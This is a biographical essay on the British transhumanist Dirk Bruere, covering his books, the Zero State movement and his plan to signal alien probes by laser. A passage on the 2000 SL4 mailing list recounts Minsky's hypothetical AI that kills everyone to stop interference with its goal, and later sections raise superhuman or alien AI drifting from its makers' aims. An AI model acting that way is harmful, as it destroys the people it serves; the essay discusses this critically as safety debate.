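# Dirk Bruere: British transhumanist, engineer, writer and organiser

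## Engineering, mailing lists and The Consensus, to 2002

Dirk Bruere is a British physics graduate and electronics engineer who writes about transhumanism and has helped to organise its followers. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Bruere says that in 2002 he founded The Consensus, a political party with transhumanism at its core. His name is also linked to the book *TechnoMage*, the radio show OneTribe, the futurist movement Zero State, and a proposal to signal alien probes in the solar system by laser, all from later years.

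### Education and engineering work

Bruere took a BSc in physics at the University of Nottingham and is Technical Director of Logical Automation Ltd, according to *Dirk Bruere*, an undated profile on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. A profile on the futurist site transhumanity.net describes him as a research engineer at Surface Measurement Systems who attended both Nottingham and what is now Westminster University.

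These accounts differ but could both be true. Bruere could have attended both universities and taken a physics degree at one of them, and he could have held both jobs, either at the same time or in turn. The order of the jobs is unclear. Lifeboat Foundation describes Zero State, which launched in 2011, as "new", so its profile probably dates from that year or soon after, and the directorship doesn't show what Bruere was doing in 2000. His time at Westminster would have been before 1992, when the university took its present name. Neither profile cites an independent source.

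### The mailing lists

Around 2000, transhumanists did much of their arguing by email. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls transhumanism "a loosely defined movement" that had developed over two decades, with hopes that ranged from eradicating disease to radically extending healthy life. Its main email list, the Extropians list, had links to the Extropy Institute. According to the institute's *Support our future*, Max More and Tom Bell formed it in 1990 to develop a philosophy they called "Extropy". The index *Extropians By Subject* lists 1,633 messages in the folder for August 2000, on subjects from genetically modified wheat to gun law. One thread included a proposal that extropians use neuro-linguistic programming, a set of techniques for changing thought and behaviour through language. Bruere later covered the same techniques in *TechnoMage*.

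Much of the talk on the list concerned the Singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future change too fast or too deeply to foresee. In September 1998, the list debated how much people could still predict beyond that point. Hal Finney (1998) granted that humans might be like ants compared with the minds that followed, but pointed out that ants can still predict some of what humans do. He suggested that people might likewise draw a few simple conclusions about their successors.

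SL4 was a smaller email list in the same community, devoted to the Singularity. Its name came from "shock level 4", the top level of a scale of how startling a future technology is. The list was running by March 2000, when a member posted a newspaper report on Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy had warned that machines and organisms able to copy themselves could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. In one reply, *Re: washington post article*, Greg A (2000), the head of a small automation company, wanted to continue automating but limit the growth of automation by adding a layer of "social automation" that could spread only through voluntary human commerce. His working example was a telephone secretary.

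By that autumn the members had a sharper disagreement, over whether AI would overtake people suddenly or gradually. On October 24, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) described his side of it in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and he disagreed with Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Webmind. As Yudkowsky understood him, Goertzel expected a friendly AI to pass human level slowly, while still working inside a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise more likely. He hoped to persuade Goertzel or, failing that, to get him to agree that designers should overbuild in case the rise was rapid.

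That second request is more interesting because it doesn't depend on who is right about speed. The extra precautions will have taken some effort if the rise is slow, but if it is fast and nobody took them, there may be no time to add them.

The members also disagreed about whether anyone could make such a machine friendly, and how. Yudkowsky reported an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe everybody out to stop them interfering with the work. Yudkowsky thought this was an early stage of the problem, with a minor goal overriding the major goal it was there to serve, and he complained that Minsky had gone no further.

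The method used to build an AI mattered too. Earlier that month an SL4 member had asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI. In *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000), a writer from the Singularity Institute forwarded Goertzel's answer to a worried correspondent elsewhere and told him that the institute should be the least of his worries, since it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, so the builder may not understand the result. The issue was still under discussion on SL4 four years later, when Michael Wilson (2004) argued in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* that anyone who evolved part of a general AI would hopelessly break whatever safeguards they had built into it.

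Bruere's position on any of this in 2000 is unknown. Searches by his name and by thread found no posts by him on either list, but they did not cover the archives' author indexes, so he may have written a lot there.

### The Consensus

The Consensus is almost as hard to trace. Bruere says he founded the party in 2002 with transhumanism as its core philosophy. No manifesto, membership figure or election result has been found, and his Lifeboat Foundation profile omits the party.

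The idea of such a party was not new and had already met with a cold reception. In October 1999 Brian D. Williams invited the Extropians list to draft an "Extropian Party Platform". Anders Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Extropian Party Platform*, joined what he called the choir of "Why a party?!". He objected that transhumanist views do not cover everything a government has to decide, such as labour and foreign policy. He thought it made more sense to work out which transhumanist ideas belonged in party programmes around the world.

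Others had different reasons, two of which appear in a message from Michael Lorrey (1999), *Re: Extropian Party Platform*. Fred Moulton thought the Extropy Institute was about as likely to sponsor a party as the Temperance Union was to sponsor a beer-drinking team. E. Shaun Russell agreed, and argued that philosophies tend to compromise their original values once their followers turn them into politics. To carry any weight, he said, a party must either mirror the feelings of a large part of the public or adapt its values to them. He noted that Extropy had existed for more than twelve years and had well under 1,000 members.

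The Consensus would have faced both problems. A British party could draw on only a fraction of an already tiny movement, and voters could not have worked out its position on wages or war from its transhumanist core alone. Bruere may have had policies on such issues, but without a manifesto there is no way to tell.

It is also unclear whether he ever registered the party, which could be confused with others of similar name. The election database Who Can I Vote For? has an entry, *Consensus (Deregistered)*, for a British party that left the register on December 29, 2016, and had ballot descriptions such as "Locally Informed Health and Social Care". A separate entry, *Consensus*, covers a party with the description "Green, Moderate and Financially Prudent". Each has one candidate in the database. Nothing connects either party with Bruere, and none of their ballot descriptions sounds transhumanist.

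British transhumanists had other places to meet in the years before Zero State. In his October 2004 SL4 post, Wilson said he was looking forward to hearing Bostrom speak at an ExtroBritannia event the following weekend. There is no record of whether Bruere went to such gatherings or looked for party members at them.

VICE's 2015 article *The First Transhumanist to Run for UK Office* is weak evidence that The Consensus never put up a candidate on a transhumanist platform. The title refers to Amon Twyman, the leader of the Transhumanist Party UK, who planned to stand in Kingston. But a reporter could easily have missed a small party from 2002, and Twyman decided not to run.

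## TechnoMage, The Praxis, music and radio

Bruere's two traceable books date from 2011. *TechnoMage* is a 406-page manual of occult technique, and *The Praxis* is a much shorter work of theology that proposes to give transhumanism the form of a religion. Both use the idea that our world is a computer simulation.

### TechnoMage

*TechnoMage: A Textbook of Technoshamanism* (Bruere, 2011) collects techniques for "the modification of consciousness and reality in magick". Occultists use the spelling "magick" to distinguish the practice of causing change through the will from stage conjuring. Technoshamanism uses machines to help a shaman enter a trance and deal with spirits. Lulu, a print-on-demand service, dates the paperback to February 26, 2011, but names no publisher. The book's ISBN is the first in a block of only ten, so the publisher was probably Bruere himself or a very small press.

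Mainstream scientists study some of the techniques in the book's description. Hypnosis uses focused attention to make a person more open to suggestion, and doctors have tested it in many clinical trials, including for pain. Electrical stimulation usually means passing a weak current through the brain from electrodes on the scalp, and researchers study its effects on mood and attention. Neuro-linguistic programming, the set of language techniques that came up on the Extropians list in 2000, has much weaker support.

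The effects of electromagnetic fields on the brain depend on the strength of the field. Strong magnetic pulses from a coil held over the appropriate part of the head can make a hand twitch. The effects of weak fields are much more doubtful. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger fitted volunteers with a helmet that applied weak, patterned magnetic fields to the sides of the head, and he reported that many of them felt an unseen presence. The psychologist Pehr Granqvist and colleagues (2005) tried this in Sweden under double-blind conditions, so that neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who was getting the field. They found that the field made no difference and that the volunteers' suggestibility predicted the strange experiences. Persinger objected that the Swedish team had not applied the fields properly. It is unclear whether Bruere drew on Persinger's work, but anyone who recommends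 weak fields for changing consciousness needs to address the Swedish result.

The rest of the description covers paranormal subjects, including remote viewing, the claimed ability to see distant places without using the senses, and physical mediumship, in which spirits supposedly move objects at a séance. It also covers "ultraterrestrials", beings said to be behind UFO reports and to come from a hidden side of our own world instead of another planet, and relates them to traditional demonology. Bruere's Lifeboat Foundation profile repeats the description almost word for word but stops just before this part, which makes *TechnoMage* seem a more sober book than it is.

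### From the simulation argument to magick

The description also mentions an "exotic statistical argument that this reality is a simulation". The best-known version is in Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program could be conscious. He estimates that an advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate the whole mental history of humanity many times over. If even a few civilisations did this, simulated people would far outnumber the originals.

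The mathematics is short. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive long enough to gain such computers, *i* the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and *N* the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains as many people as the real history did, the fraction of all people who are simulated is:

*p* × *i* × *N* ÷ (*p* × *i* × *N* + 1)

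Suppose that one civilisation in ten survives, one in ten of those is interested, and each of these runs a million simulations. Then *p* × *i* × *N* is 10,000, and about 99.99% of people are simulated. But if only one surviving civilisation in a billion is interested, the product falls to 0.0001 and nearly everyone is real.

Since *N* could be enormous, the result is close to 1 unless *p* or *i* is tiny. So at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can build the computers, almost none of the survivors choose to run the simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves. The third also assumes that people who can't tell whether they are simulated should judge their chances by the proportion of people who are. Bostrom stops there because nobody knows *p* or *i*. He suggested dividing belief roughly evenly among the three.

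*TechnoMage* promises the ramifications of living in a simulation "from an 'operational magick' point of view", which presumably means magick that gets practical results. Even if we are in a simulation, the simulation argument doesn't show that such magick is possible. It concerns how many simulated people there are and leaves open what they can do. A programmer can simulate a storm without giving it any way to change the program.

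For magick to work in a simulation, the people inside would need some way to influence it. The program might have a flaw they could exploit, its builders might have left some controls within reach, or whoever runs it might be watching and granting requests, although that sounds more like prayer. Each of these is possible but needs its own evidence. A reliable magical effect would be a remarkable discovery whether or not we were simulated, and the simulation could at most explain it once experiments had established it.

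It isn't clear from the book's description how Bruere made the connection. His other book comes closer to an answer, because in it he treated whoever runs the simulation as a person.

### The Praxis and the case for a religion

Bruere published *The Praxis: A Transcendent Theology of the Spiritual and Temporal* in 2011. A Zero State website lists it as a project of Zero State Media and posted it in May 2012, which may be why Dissident Voice's *The Spirit of Progress* (2014) calls it a 2012 booklet. The most detailed account of its argument is an October 2012 summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Bruere evidently wrote the summary himself, since it refers to criteria that "I listed" in the book.

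The reviews came from people sympathetic to the project. Giulio Prisco (2012), in *The Praxis, by Dirk Bruere (Book Review)*, urged readers to buy the book at once. He was president of the Italian Transhumanist Association, had known Bruere online for many years, and wrote that "Dirk's universe is the same as mine." The Dissident Voice article presents the views of the Mont Order, a former club of religious students that counted Bruere as a participant. Both reviews are useful for learning what the book contains, but less useful for judging whether it is right.

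In the introduction, which Prisco quotes, Bruere complained that transhumanism deals with death, immortality and the destiny of the universe but refuses to act like a faith. He wrote that its followers, mostly male and mostly atheists, dismissed spirituality and so alienated "a large percentage of the population". This was partly a recruiting problem, which a party like The Consensus would also have had.

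He then matched transhumanist hopes to religious ones. He described life extension as the last attempt to eat from the Tree of Life in Genesis, uploading (copying a mind into a computer) as the transmigration of souls, and the Singularity as the Apocalypse. He saw the philosopher David Pearce's plan to abolish suffering throughout nature, by genetic engineering and other means, as the fulfilment of Buddhism. Bruere felt closest to the Gnostics, early religious groups who sought salvation through knowledge instead of faith. According to Dissident Voice, he also compared cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of later revival, to Egyptian-style mummification.

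These parallels are real enough, but critics of transhumanism can also use them to dismiss it as wishful thinking. The fact that people have always wanted to live forever is not evidence for or against technology making it possible.

Superhuman AI had the role of the Messiah. Bruere called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and thought that building them would amount to creating gods. They might solve the problems that had defeated us, but they might also judge us. Dissident Voice quotes his warning that we may "ultimately be held accountable by our own creations". On SL4 in 2000, Yudkowsky and others had a different concern, which was how to make a powerful AI friendly to begin with. Neither Bruere's summary nor the two reviews describe a method for doing this.

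### Raising the dead

*The Praxis* is mainly about resurrection. Bruere started from the idea that a future civilisation could rebuild a dead person from records such as DNA, photographs, medical files and writings. It would look for a simulated person who, at the right moment, wrote exactly the words the original had written.

He acknowledged this difficulty in his summary on IEET, where he put the number of possible brain states at 10^(10^16) and calculated that the information a person leaves behind is at least three orders of magnitude too little to identify one of them. Identifying one state takes 10^16 decimal digits of information, or about 4,000 terabytes. On his estimate, a person leaves at most a thousandth of that, about 4 terabytes. The reconstructor would have to guess the rest, including, in his example, what he had for breakfast on January 1, 1990.

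Bruere thought even a wrong guess about breakfast mattered. He wanted his own consciousness to continue, and an imperfect copy would be "a nearly identical twin, but not the real me".

His solution relied on a multiverse in which every possible state exists somewhere. If the reconstructor fills the gaps at random, different versions of the dead person appear in different branches, and at least one matches the original exactly, so the real person wakes up somewhere. The family gets someone who fits all their records.

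This is ingenious, but the chance that any particular family gets the exact match is about one in 10^(10^16). By Bruere's own standard, practically every family that revived a parent would be living with somebody else. And if every possible state already exists somewhere, so does the perfect copy, whether or not anyone tries to make it, so the reconstruction seems to add nothing except perhaps more places where the copy exists.

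Bruere took the same reasoning further with quantum immortality. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome happens in some branch, and we can only experience branches in which we survive. A man with a gun to his head might find that it misfires. Someone under the guillotine has no comparable escape, so Bruere argued that the most likely way for that person's experience to continue was to wake in a reconstruction. He thought it much less likely that aliens would arrive and reattach the head. He also concluded that as we age and our survival becomes less probable, we become more likely to be in a simulation.

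The weak point is the step from "I will only experience the branches where I survive" to "I should expect to survive". On any theory, nobody experiences being dead, and we don't usually take that as a reason to expect immortality.

### Who runs the simulation

Bostrom left open whether advanced civilisations would want to simulate their ancestors. Bruere proposed grief as a motive. Some people alive today may live to become posthuman, he argued, but many of their parents and grandparents will not, so billions of posthumans would run simulations to get their families back. Ours is also the most richly recorded period so far, and he expected it to be the last before the Singularity. He concluded that we are overwhelmingly likely to be in one of these simulations.

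Bruere cited the halting problem to explain why a builder would replay a whole life to get only the person at the end of it. The halting problem is the proof that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will ever stop. He took it to mean that one cannot in general get a program's output without running the steps in between. But a result about programs in general doesn't rule out a shortcut in a particular case. A builder who is willing to guess 99.9% of a brain state might also guess the finished brain without running anybody's life.

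Bruere's method also raises a moral problem. He wanted to eliminate all involuntary suffering, yet the method would repeat every illness and war that the dead lived through. He replied that this suffering is a necessary part of resurrection into a far better world. Posthumans who shared his aim might not accept that, and if nearly all of them refused, the result would be the possibility Bostrom described, in which almost nobody runs such simulations.

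Prisco also credits Bruere with the idea that the simulation runs in the mind of an artilect and not on a lifeless machine. The reasoning is that consciousness emerges from any sufficiently complex computing system, and a computer able to contain our world would be far more complex than we are, so it must be conscious, a "who". Bruere called the simulated world "Maya", after a term in Hindu philosophy, and whoever generates it "Shen", from Chinese religion. He added that Shen might be you, at a later stage of your evolution, curious to see how your life would have gone if you had taken other paths.

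It doesn't follow that the computer is a person. A system could contain many minds without having one of its own, and complexity alone may not be enough for consciousness. Still, the idea that it is one would help *TechnoMage* most, because a person might notice what we do and respond. Magick fits the curious simulator better than the grieving one. Somebody trying to recreate a dead parent exactly has good reason to prevent it, since any change to the life would produce the wrong person.

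### The fellowship

Resurrection might take centuries, and Bruere realised that family feeling would not last that long. He would try to bring back his own parents, but not a medieval peasant only vaguely related to him. "Who speaks for them?" he asked. Religions can outlast people, companies and nations, so a religion had a practical use in passing the promise of resurrection on to people not yet born.

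The Praxis was therefore also an organisation, which Prisco describes as the spiritual part of Zero State. Bruere took the name from the Greek word for putting a philosophy into practice. He listed ten things a religion must provide, including a doctrine, an ethical framework, a mission, hope in adversity and a community, and explained how The Praxis would supply each. Its ethical rule was to be the kind of person whom others would want to bring back unaltered. This rule is easy to remember, but it makes goodness depend on the tastes of whoever controls the technology for bringing people back.

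Some people would fail the test. Bruere didn't want Jack the Ripper or the serial killer Ted Bundy revived with godlike powers. He called the sorting of such cases Judgment Day and admitted that he didn't know where to draw the line. The revivers could leave such a person dead, alter their personality to remove the wish to do harm, or find a turning point in their past and have their life go the other way.

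Membership was by invitation, and members were to invite only real friends. Bruere's test of a friend was whether you would lend them money and expect to get it back, and vice versa. New members swore to resurrect "the willing dead" if they ever had the power, to tell them the truth about their situation, and to help them reach whatever afterlife they had hoped for. The word "willing" gives the dead some say, but the oath as he quotes it includes no way to find out what they wanted.

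The book also outlines ceremonies for birth, initiation, marriage and death, with holy days as social occasions. Bruere thought it impossible to overstate how much ritual helps to bind a group and pass on its message intact. He left out the threats and coercion that he said the major religions had used. The list of the dead to be remembered began with Fred Chamberlain of the Terasem Movement, a group that hopes to preserve people's minds through digital records. It is unknown how many people took the oath or whether anyone held the ceremonies.

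### Radio and music

The Lifeboat Foundation profile also refers readers to "his radio show OneTribe". No episodes or schedules have turned up, so its dates, subjects and any co-presenter are unknown. There is no reliable evidence of any particular band, instrument or recording of his, or that he took part in the documentary *The Human Machine*.

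## Zero State and the plan to signal alien probes, from 2011

Zero State (ZS) set out to become a virtual state whose members help one another. Amon Twyman, who later led the Transhumanist Party UK, founded it on May 1, 2011. ZS texts give the year as 12011, using a calendar that adds 10,000 years to cover the whole history of settled human life. Bruere was a founder member, and ten years later he published, under the movement's name, a plan to invite alien probes to make contact.

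### A state without territory

Twyman has used several names, including Amon Kalkin, according to I Am Transhuman's *Amon Twyman*. As Kalkin, he explained ZS to Hank Pellissier in a September 2012 interview. He wanted it to become a counterweight to governments, companies and churches, with members around the world who shared tools and resources. He admitted that ZS might not be able to change even one nation, but thought it could build a network of people who supported each other. Its interests included life extension, AI, basic income and Bitcoin.

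Twyman did want a little territory for ZS, and hoped to set up a "Home Base" in a country where the law would allow what transhumanists wanted to do. He gave the example of cryonics, where strict euthanasia laws prevent anyone from freezing a patient under the best conditions. He liked New Zealand, but expected a small movement to have more influence in a small island nation such as Kiribati or Vanuatu. There is no sign that ZS ever opened such a base.

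In 2012 the movement had a little under 200 registered members and about six times as many informal members online. Twyman estimated that it represented about half of the UK transhumanist community, which is hard to reconcile with his other figures. Roughly half of the members lived in the US, so no more than about 100 registered members can have lived in Britain, while the London Futurists group alone had around 500 people online.

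Twyman's politics were collectivist in the sense that he wanted society to support its members. He opposed totalitarianism and economic libertarianism, and favoured some meritocracy to balance direct democracy. He told Pellissier that ZS was known for being much more political than transhumanists usually are.

### Bruere's part in the movement

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Bruere was head of the Politics/Religion/Philosophy Division. He had already founded a party and written *The Praxis*. He was also "nominal head/coordinator" of Zero State. The word "nominal" suggests that he had little power to give orders, as expected in a volunteer movement.

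In December 2014 Bruere gave his own account of ZS. He was unhappy with mainstream transhumanism and wanted a movement based on mutual aid. ZS had eight principles and open membership, and its members would make decisions by direct democracy, with a tie-breaker.

A tie-breaker does much less to balance direct democracy than the meritocracy Twyman had mentioned, because it matters only when a vote is tied. If 200 members voted yes or no at random, they would tie about 6% of the time. With 20 members, they would tie about 18% of the time, so a tie-breaker has more influence when few people vote.

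Open membership is harder to combine with direct democracy. A group this small could lose control of its policy if a hundred strangers joined and voted together. The Praxis didn't have this problem, since people could join only by invitation. The eight principles would give ZS some protection, provided a majority couldn't rewrite them.

Twyman (2018), in *ZS2.0*, wrote that the movement had started energetically, soon run into a problem common across the internet, and then gone through a fallow period. He announced a relaunch at the end of December 2017 and meant it to last through 2018, with a shift from theory to action. He said his articles about the relaunch would be his last on ZS ideas for the foreseeable future, because he wanted to concentrate on events, releases and project teams. According to an undated profile, I Am Transhuman's *M. Amon Twyman*, all his current projects come under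 a think tank called Blackstar Systems.

Bruere was still using the ZS name in November 2021, when he gave his affiliation as "House Tal Shiar, Zero State". The Tal Shiar are the Romulan secret police in *Star Trek*. No membership figure for ZS has turned up from that time, so it is hard to tell how large the movement was by then.

### From distant stars to nearby probes

METI, or Messaging Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence, means deliberately sending signals to possible alien civilisations or their machines. Bruere sets out a plan for amateurs to do this in *Messaging Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence (METI)*, version 2.0 of which dates from November 2021. The date of the earlier version is unknown, but he probably wrote most of the text in late 2017 or early 2018, because he treats a June 2017 paper as the latest development and describes a signalling programme planned for 2018 as still to come.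 He also refers readers to Maplin, a British electronics chain that collapsed in February 2018, for a cable.

The usual difficulty with METI is distance. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope sent a short message towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away, so a reply could not arrive for about 50,000 years. Bruere did not consider it a serious attempt at contact, and he thought nobody had kept one up for long.

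Bruere found a cheaper method in the 2017 paper, in which Michael Hippke calculated that a laser of about 1 watt, with mirrors a metre wide, might send megabits of data per second over four light years. The receiver would have to sit where the Sun's gravity focuses light, which Bruere put at about 600 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Voyager 1, our most distant spacecraft, was at about 140 times the Earth's distance. But Bruere pointed out that if aliens already had receivers this good, an amateur could afford the transmitter.

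Bruere then chose a much closer target, alien Von Neumann probes. These are hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on to other stars. He thought they were the best way to explore the galaxy and could be around almost every star within ten million years.

That figure is reasonable if the probes are fast. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so they would have to spread at an average of 1% of the speed of light. A probe that travelled at 10% of light speed to a star ten light years away would take 100 years, and could then spend 900 years building copies and still maintain that average. Voyager 1 moves at about 0.006% of light speed, and nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

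It doesn't follow that the probes are here. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used much the same reasoning to argue that we are alone, because if anybody had built such probes they would have arrived, and we don't see any. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that a sensible civilisation would not build machines that multiply without limit. Bruere took a third position, that there is a "strong possibility" of probes in the solar system which we have not noticed. A small, quiet object on the Moon or elsewhere along the Earth's orbit would be hard to find. But that also means our failure to see any probes, which Tipler counted as evidence, can't be used to test Bruere's claim.

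Bruere also gave reasons for aliens to be interested in us. The Earth has had an oxygen atmosphere and vegetation for about 300 million years. The rectangular outlines of cities and fields appeared in the past 10,000 years and industrial pollution in the past 300, followed by radio signals and nuclear explosions.

The more recent signs can't have brought a probe from very far away, because their light had to reach the probe's makers before they could launch it. If they launched it on seeing the first rectangles and it travelled at 10% of light speed, it could be here by now only if they lived within about 900 light years. For pollution the limit is about 27 light years. Bruere allowed for civilisations a few thousand light years away. A probe from that distance would have been sent because its makers had detected oxygen, or because they were sending probes everywhere.

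### The AI on board

Bruere wrote that the probes would "almost certainly" carry AI at or beyond human level. He gave no separate argument for this, but he expected the probes to repair themselves, last for perhaps tens of millions of years and outlive the species that sent them. A machine that has to handle unforeseen faults and surroundings alone for that long would benefit from being very intelligent.

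Copying doesn't strictly require thinking. Bacteria have copied themselves for billions of years without it, and a probe could perhaps do its job with a large set of fixed routines. But Bruere's plan has to assume that the probes can think, because otherwise they couldn't understand an invitation and decide to answer it.

The plan also relies on the probe knowing English, because Bruere would send the message in plain English using ASCII, a standard code that represents each letter as a number. He thought a local probe would have been monitoring our radio and television and would "almost certainly" understand all the major languages. He therefore saw no need to invent a code that any intelligent being could work out, as designers of interstellar messages usually try to do.

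This is one of the better parts of his argument. Language models can now learn many languages from text alone, and a probe that had received decades of television would also have pictures to go with the words. But a dormant probe, or one that checked the atmosphere once every thousand years, would have missed the broadcasts.

Bruere argued that a listening probe would not have made contact yet because Earth had never issued "a specific invitation to communicate or visit". But Allen Tough, a Canadian futures researcher, had put one on the web in 1996, addressed to any alien intelligence able to read it. Although Bruere could reply that a laser aimed at the right place is harder to miss than a website, a probe that follows our broadcasts and understands our communications protocols might well have found the website too.

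Bruere had much less to say about what the AI would want. In *The Praxis* he had warned that superhuman machines might judge the people who made them, but the METI paper contains no similar warning about alien machines. After running for a million years, a probe may no longer have the aims its makers gave it, and copying errors could have changed later generations. An intelligence beyond ours could also understand an invitation perfectly and accept it for its own reasons.

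### How far the beam would carry

Bruere gives the example of a 1 W green laser whose beam spreads by 1 milliradian, or one metre per kilometre. At 1 km the beam is about a metre wide, so its intensity is about 1 watt per square metre (W/m²). At 2 km it covers four times the area, so the intensity falls to a quarter.

He then asked how far away a person could see it. He assumed that 1,000 photons a second must enter the eye, which is deliberately ten times the limit he gives for an eye adapted to the dark. For an eye with an opening of 100 mm², this works out at 3.5 × 10⁻¹² W/m². The range in kilometres is therefore:

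√(1 ÷ (3.5 × 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 535,000

The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so someone standing there should be able to see the laser. Halving the beam's spread would double the range, while doubling the power would extend it by only about 40%.

The pupil in this example is too big. An opening of 100 mm² is more than 11 mm across, but a human pupil opens to about 7 mm. With a real pupil and the same 1,000 photons, the range drops to about 330,000 km, slightly less than the distance to the Moon. The same mistake affects his claim that a 100 mm telescope would improve visibility by more than 100 times, since it gathers about 79 times as much light as his assumed eye and about 200 times as much as a real one.

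An advanced probe would not depend on a human eye, so these slips do little harm. The distance to his targets matters more. Apart from the Moon's poles and caverns, Bruere's main targets were L4 and L5, two points on the Earth's orbit where a small object can hold its position with little fuel. One is 60 degrees ahead of the Earth and the other 60 degrees behind, each 150 million km away.

Bruere did not work out his example for that distance. The beam would be 150,000 km wide there, and the probe would need a collector about 3.2 m across to catch the same 1,000 photons a second. An advanced probe could have one, but that is a large telescope to keep pointed at the Earth for millions of years. His original calculation would roughly apply to the L4 and L5 points of the Earth-Moon system, which are as far away as the Moon, but he specified the ones on the Earth's orbit around the Sun.

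He also left out the glare of the Earth behind the beam. From the Moon, even a half-lit Earth would be billions of times as bright as the laser, so the naked eye could not see the laser. A telescope could be aimed at just the dark part of the planet, and a filter could block other colours. The best time to signal the Moon would be at full moon, when the Earth's night side faces it. Conditions are never as good at L4 and L5, where the Earth always looks about three-quarters lit.

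A beam from the Earth can't shine into the caverns, so a probe in one would need a sensor on the surface.

### The equipment

The first version of the equipment was a 1 W laser attached to a telescopic sight, on a motorised mount that compensates for the Earth's rotation. Bruere then planned to add optics to control the spread of the beam, and a receiver with a filter for the laser's colour, in case the probe replied with light of the same colour. For the final version he wanted a pulsed industrial laser with an average power of about 200 W. He budgeted around $30,000 for all the hardware.

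Bruere expected this last laser to reach a similar system beyond the orbit of Jupiter. With the beam from his first example and a 200 mm receiving telescope, it would reach only about 134 million km, less than the distance to L4. Reaching Jupiter at its closest would require narrowing the beam to about a fifth of a milliradian. Good optics could do that, and pulses are easier to detect than steady light, so his claim is plausible, but it depends on the beam's divergence, which he didn't give.

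He compared the lasers to loaded firearms and warned that they can blind people nearby and start fires. He did not mention aircraft, although the lasers could dazzle a pilot several kilometres away.

### Whether to send the invitation

Many scientists object to METI because a message could attract the attention of something dangerous, and nobody could take it back. In February 2015, scientists discussed the question at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. One result was a statement that a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" must come before any message. The scientist and novelist David Brin, who took part in the discussion, argues for "conversation, patience and due diligence" in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*.

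Bruere replied that this should not apply to local METI and that we should send the invitation now. He thought it "beyond reasonable doubt" that any aliens able to receive it, in the solar system or within a few tens of light years, already knew about us. The physicist James Benford had made a similar argument about local probes, which he called "Lurkers", in *A SETI Search of Earth's Co-orbitals* (Centauri Dreams, 2019). He presumed that they knew we had radar. Benford also mentioned an earlier suggestion by the physicist Paul Davies to send a message to the Lagrange points, so Bruere was not the first to think of them as a place for contact.

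Physics supports Bruere on one point, that the beam would pose little risk of alerting distant civilisations. Some of the light would miss the probe and carry on into space, but it would soon be too faint to matter. Ten light years away, a telescope 39 m wide would catch about one photon a month from the 1 W beam.

His reply is less convincing for the probe itself, which may have detected us but have a rule against approaching until we ask. Bruere evidently hoped for something like this, since he thought the missing step was an invitation. But an invitation is only worth sending if it could change what the probe does, and that possibility worries the people who want a discussion first.

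The plan also raises the question of who gets to invite a visitor to Earth. Bruere would have lost little by discussing this briefly before sending the signal, because a probe that has waited thousands of years can wait a few more.

Others have looked for local probes without signalling them. Cowing (2021), in *Search For An Alien Communication From The Solar System To A Neighbor Star*, reported one such search in the same month as Bruere's version 2.0. The astronomers Michaël Gillon and Artem Burdanov also started from the idea that self-copying probes had explored the galaxy and formed a communication network. They looked for a probe that might be using the Sun's gravity to focus a signal on the nearby star Wolf 359. Seen from Wolf 359, the Earth crosses the face of the Sun, so the Earth would pass through the beam once a year.

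Their telescopes in Chile could have detected a steady signal as weak as 1 W but found nothing, Centauri Dreams reported. This is evidence against a probe that was transmitting to Wolf 359 in that way at the time, but it reveals little about one that stays silent until contacted. Bruere's method is better suited to finding that kind of probe. If he got no answer, though, he would learn almost nothing, because the probe might be absent, inactive, looking elsewhere or unwilling to reply.

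There is no record that Bruere ever sent the message. In the paper he wrote only that ZS intended to send it. He had assembled a basic laser and sight and mounted them on a camera tripod for alignment, but he was still looking for collaborators and sponsors. He had not chosen a site either, though he favoured Provo, Utah, over Britain because of its clear skies.

The METI paper, published a year before ChatGPT's release, is Bruere's latest known dated writing and contains his last known statement about AI. His views on AI systems built since then are unknown, although he may have discussed them on Facebook or X, where the Lifeboat Foundation directs his readers.
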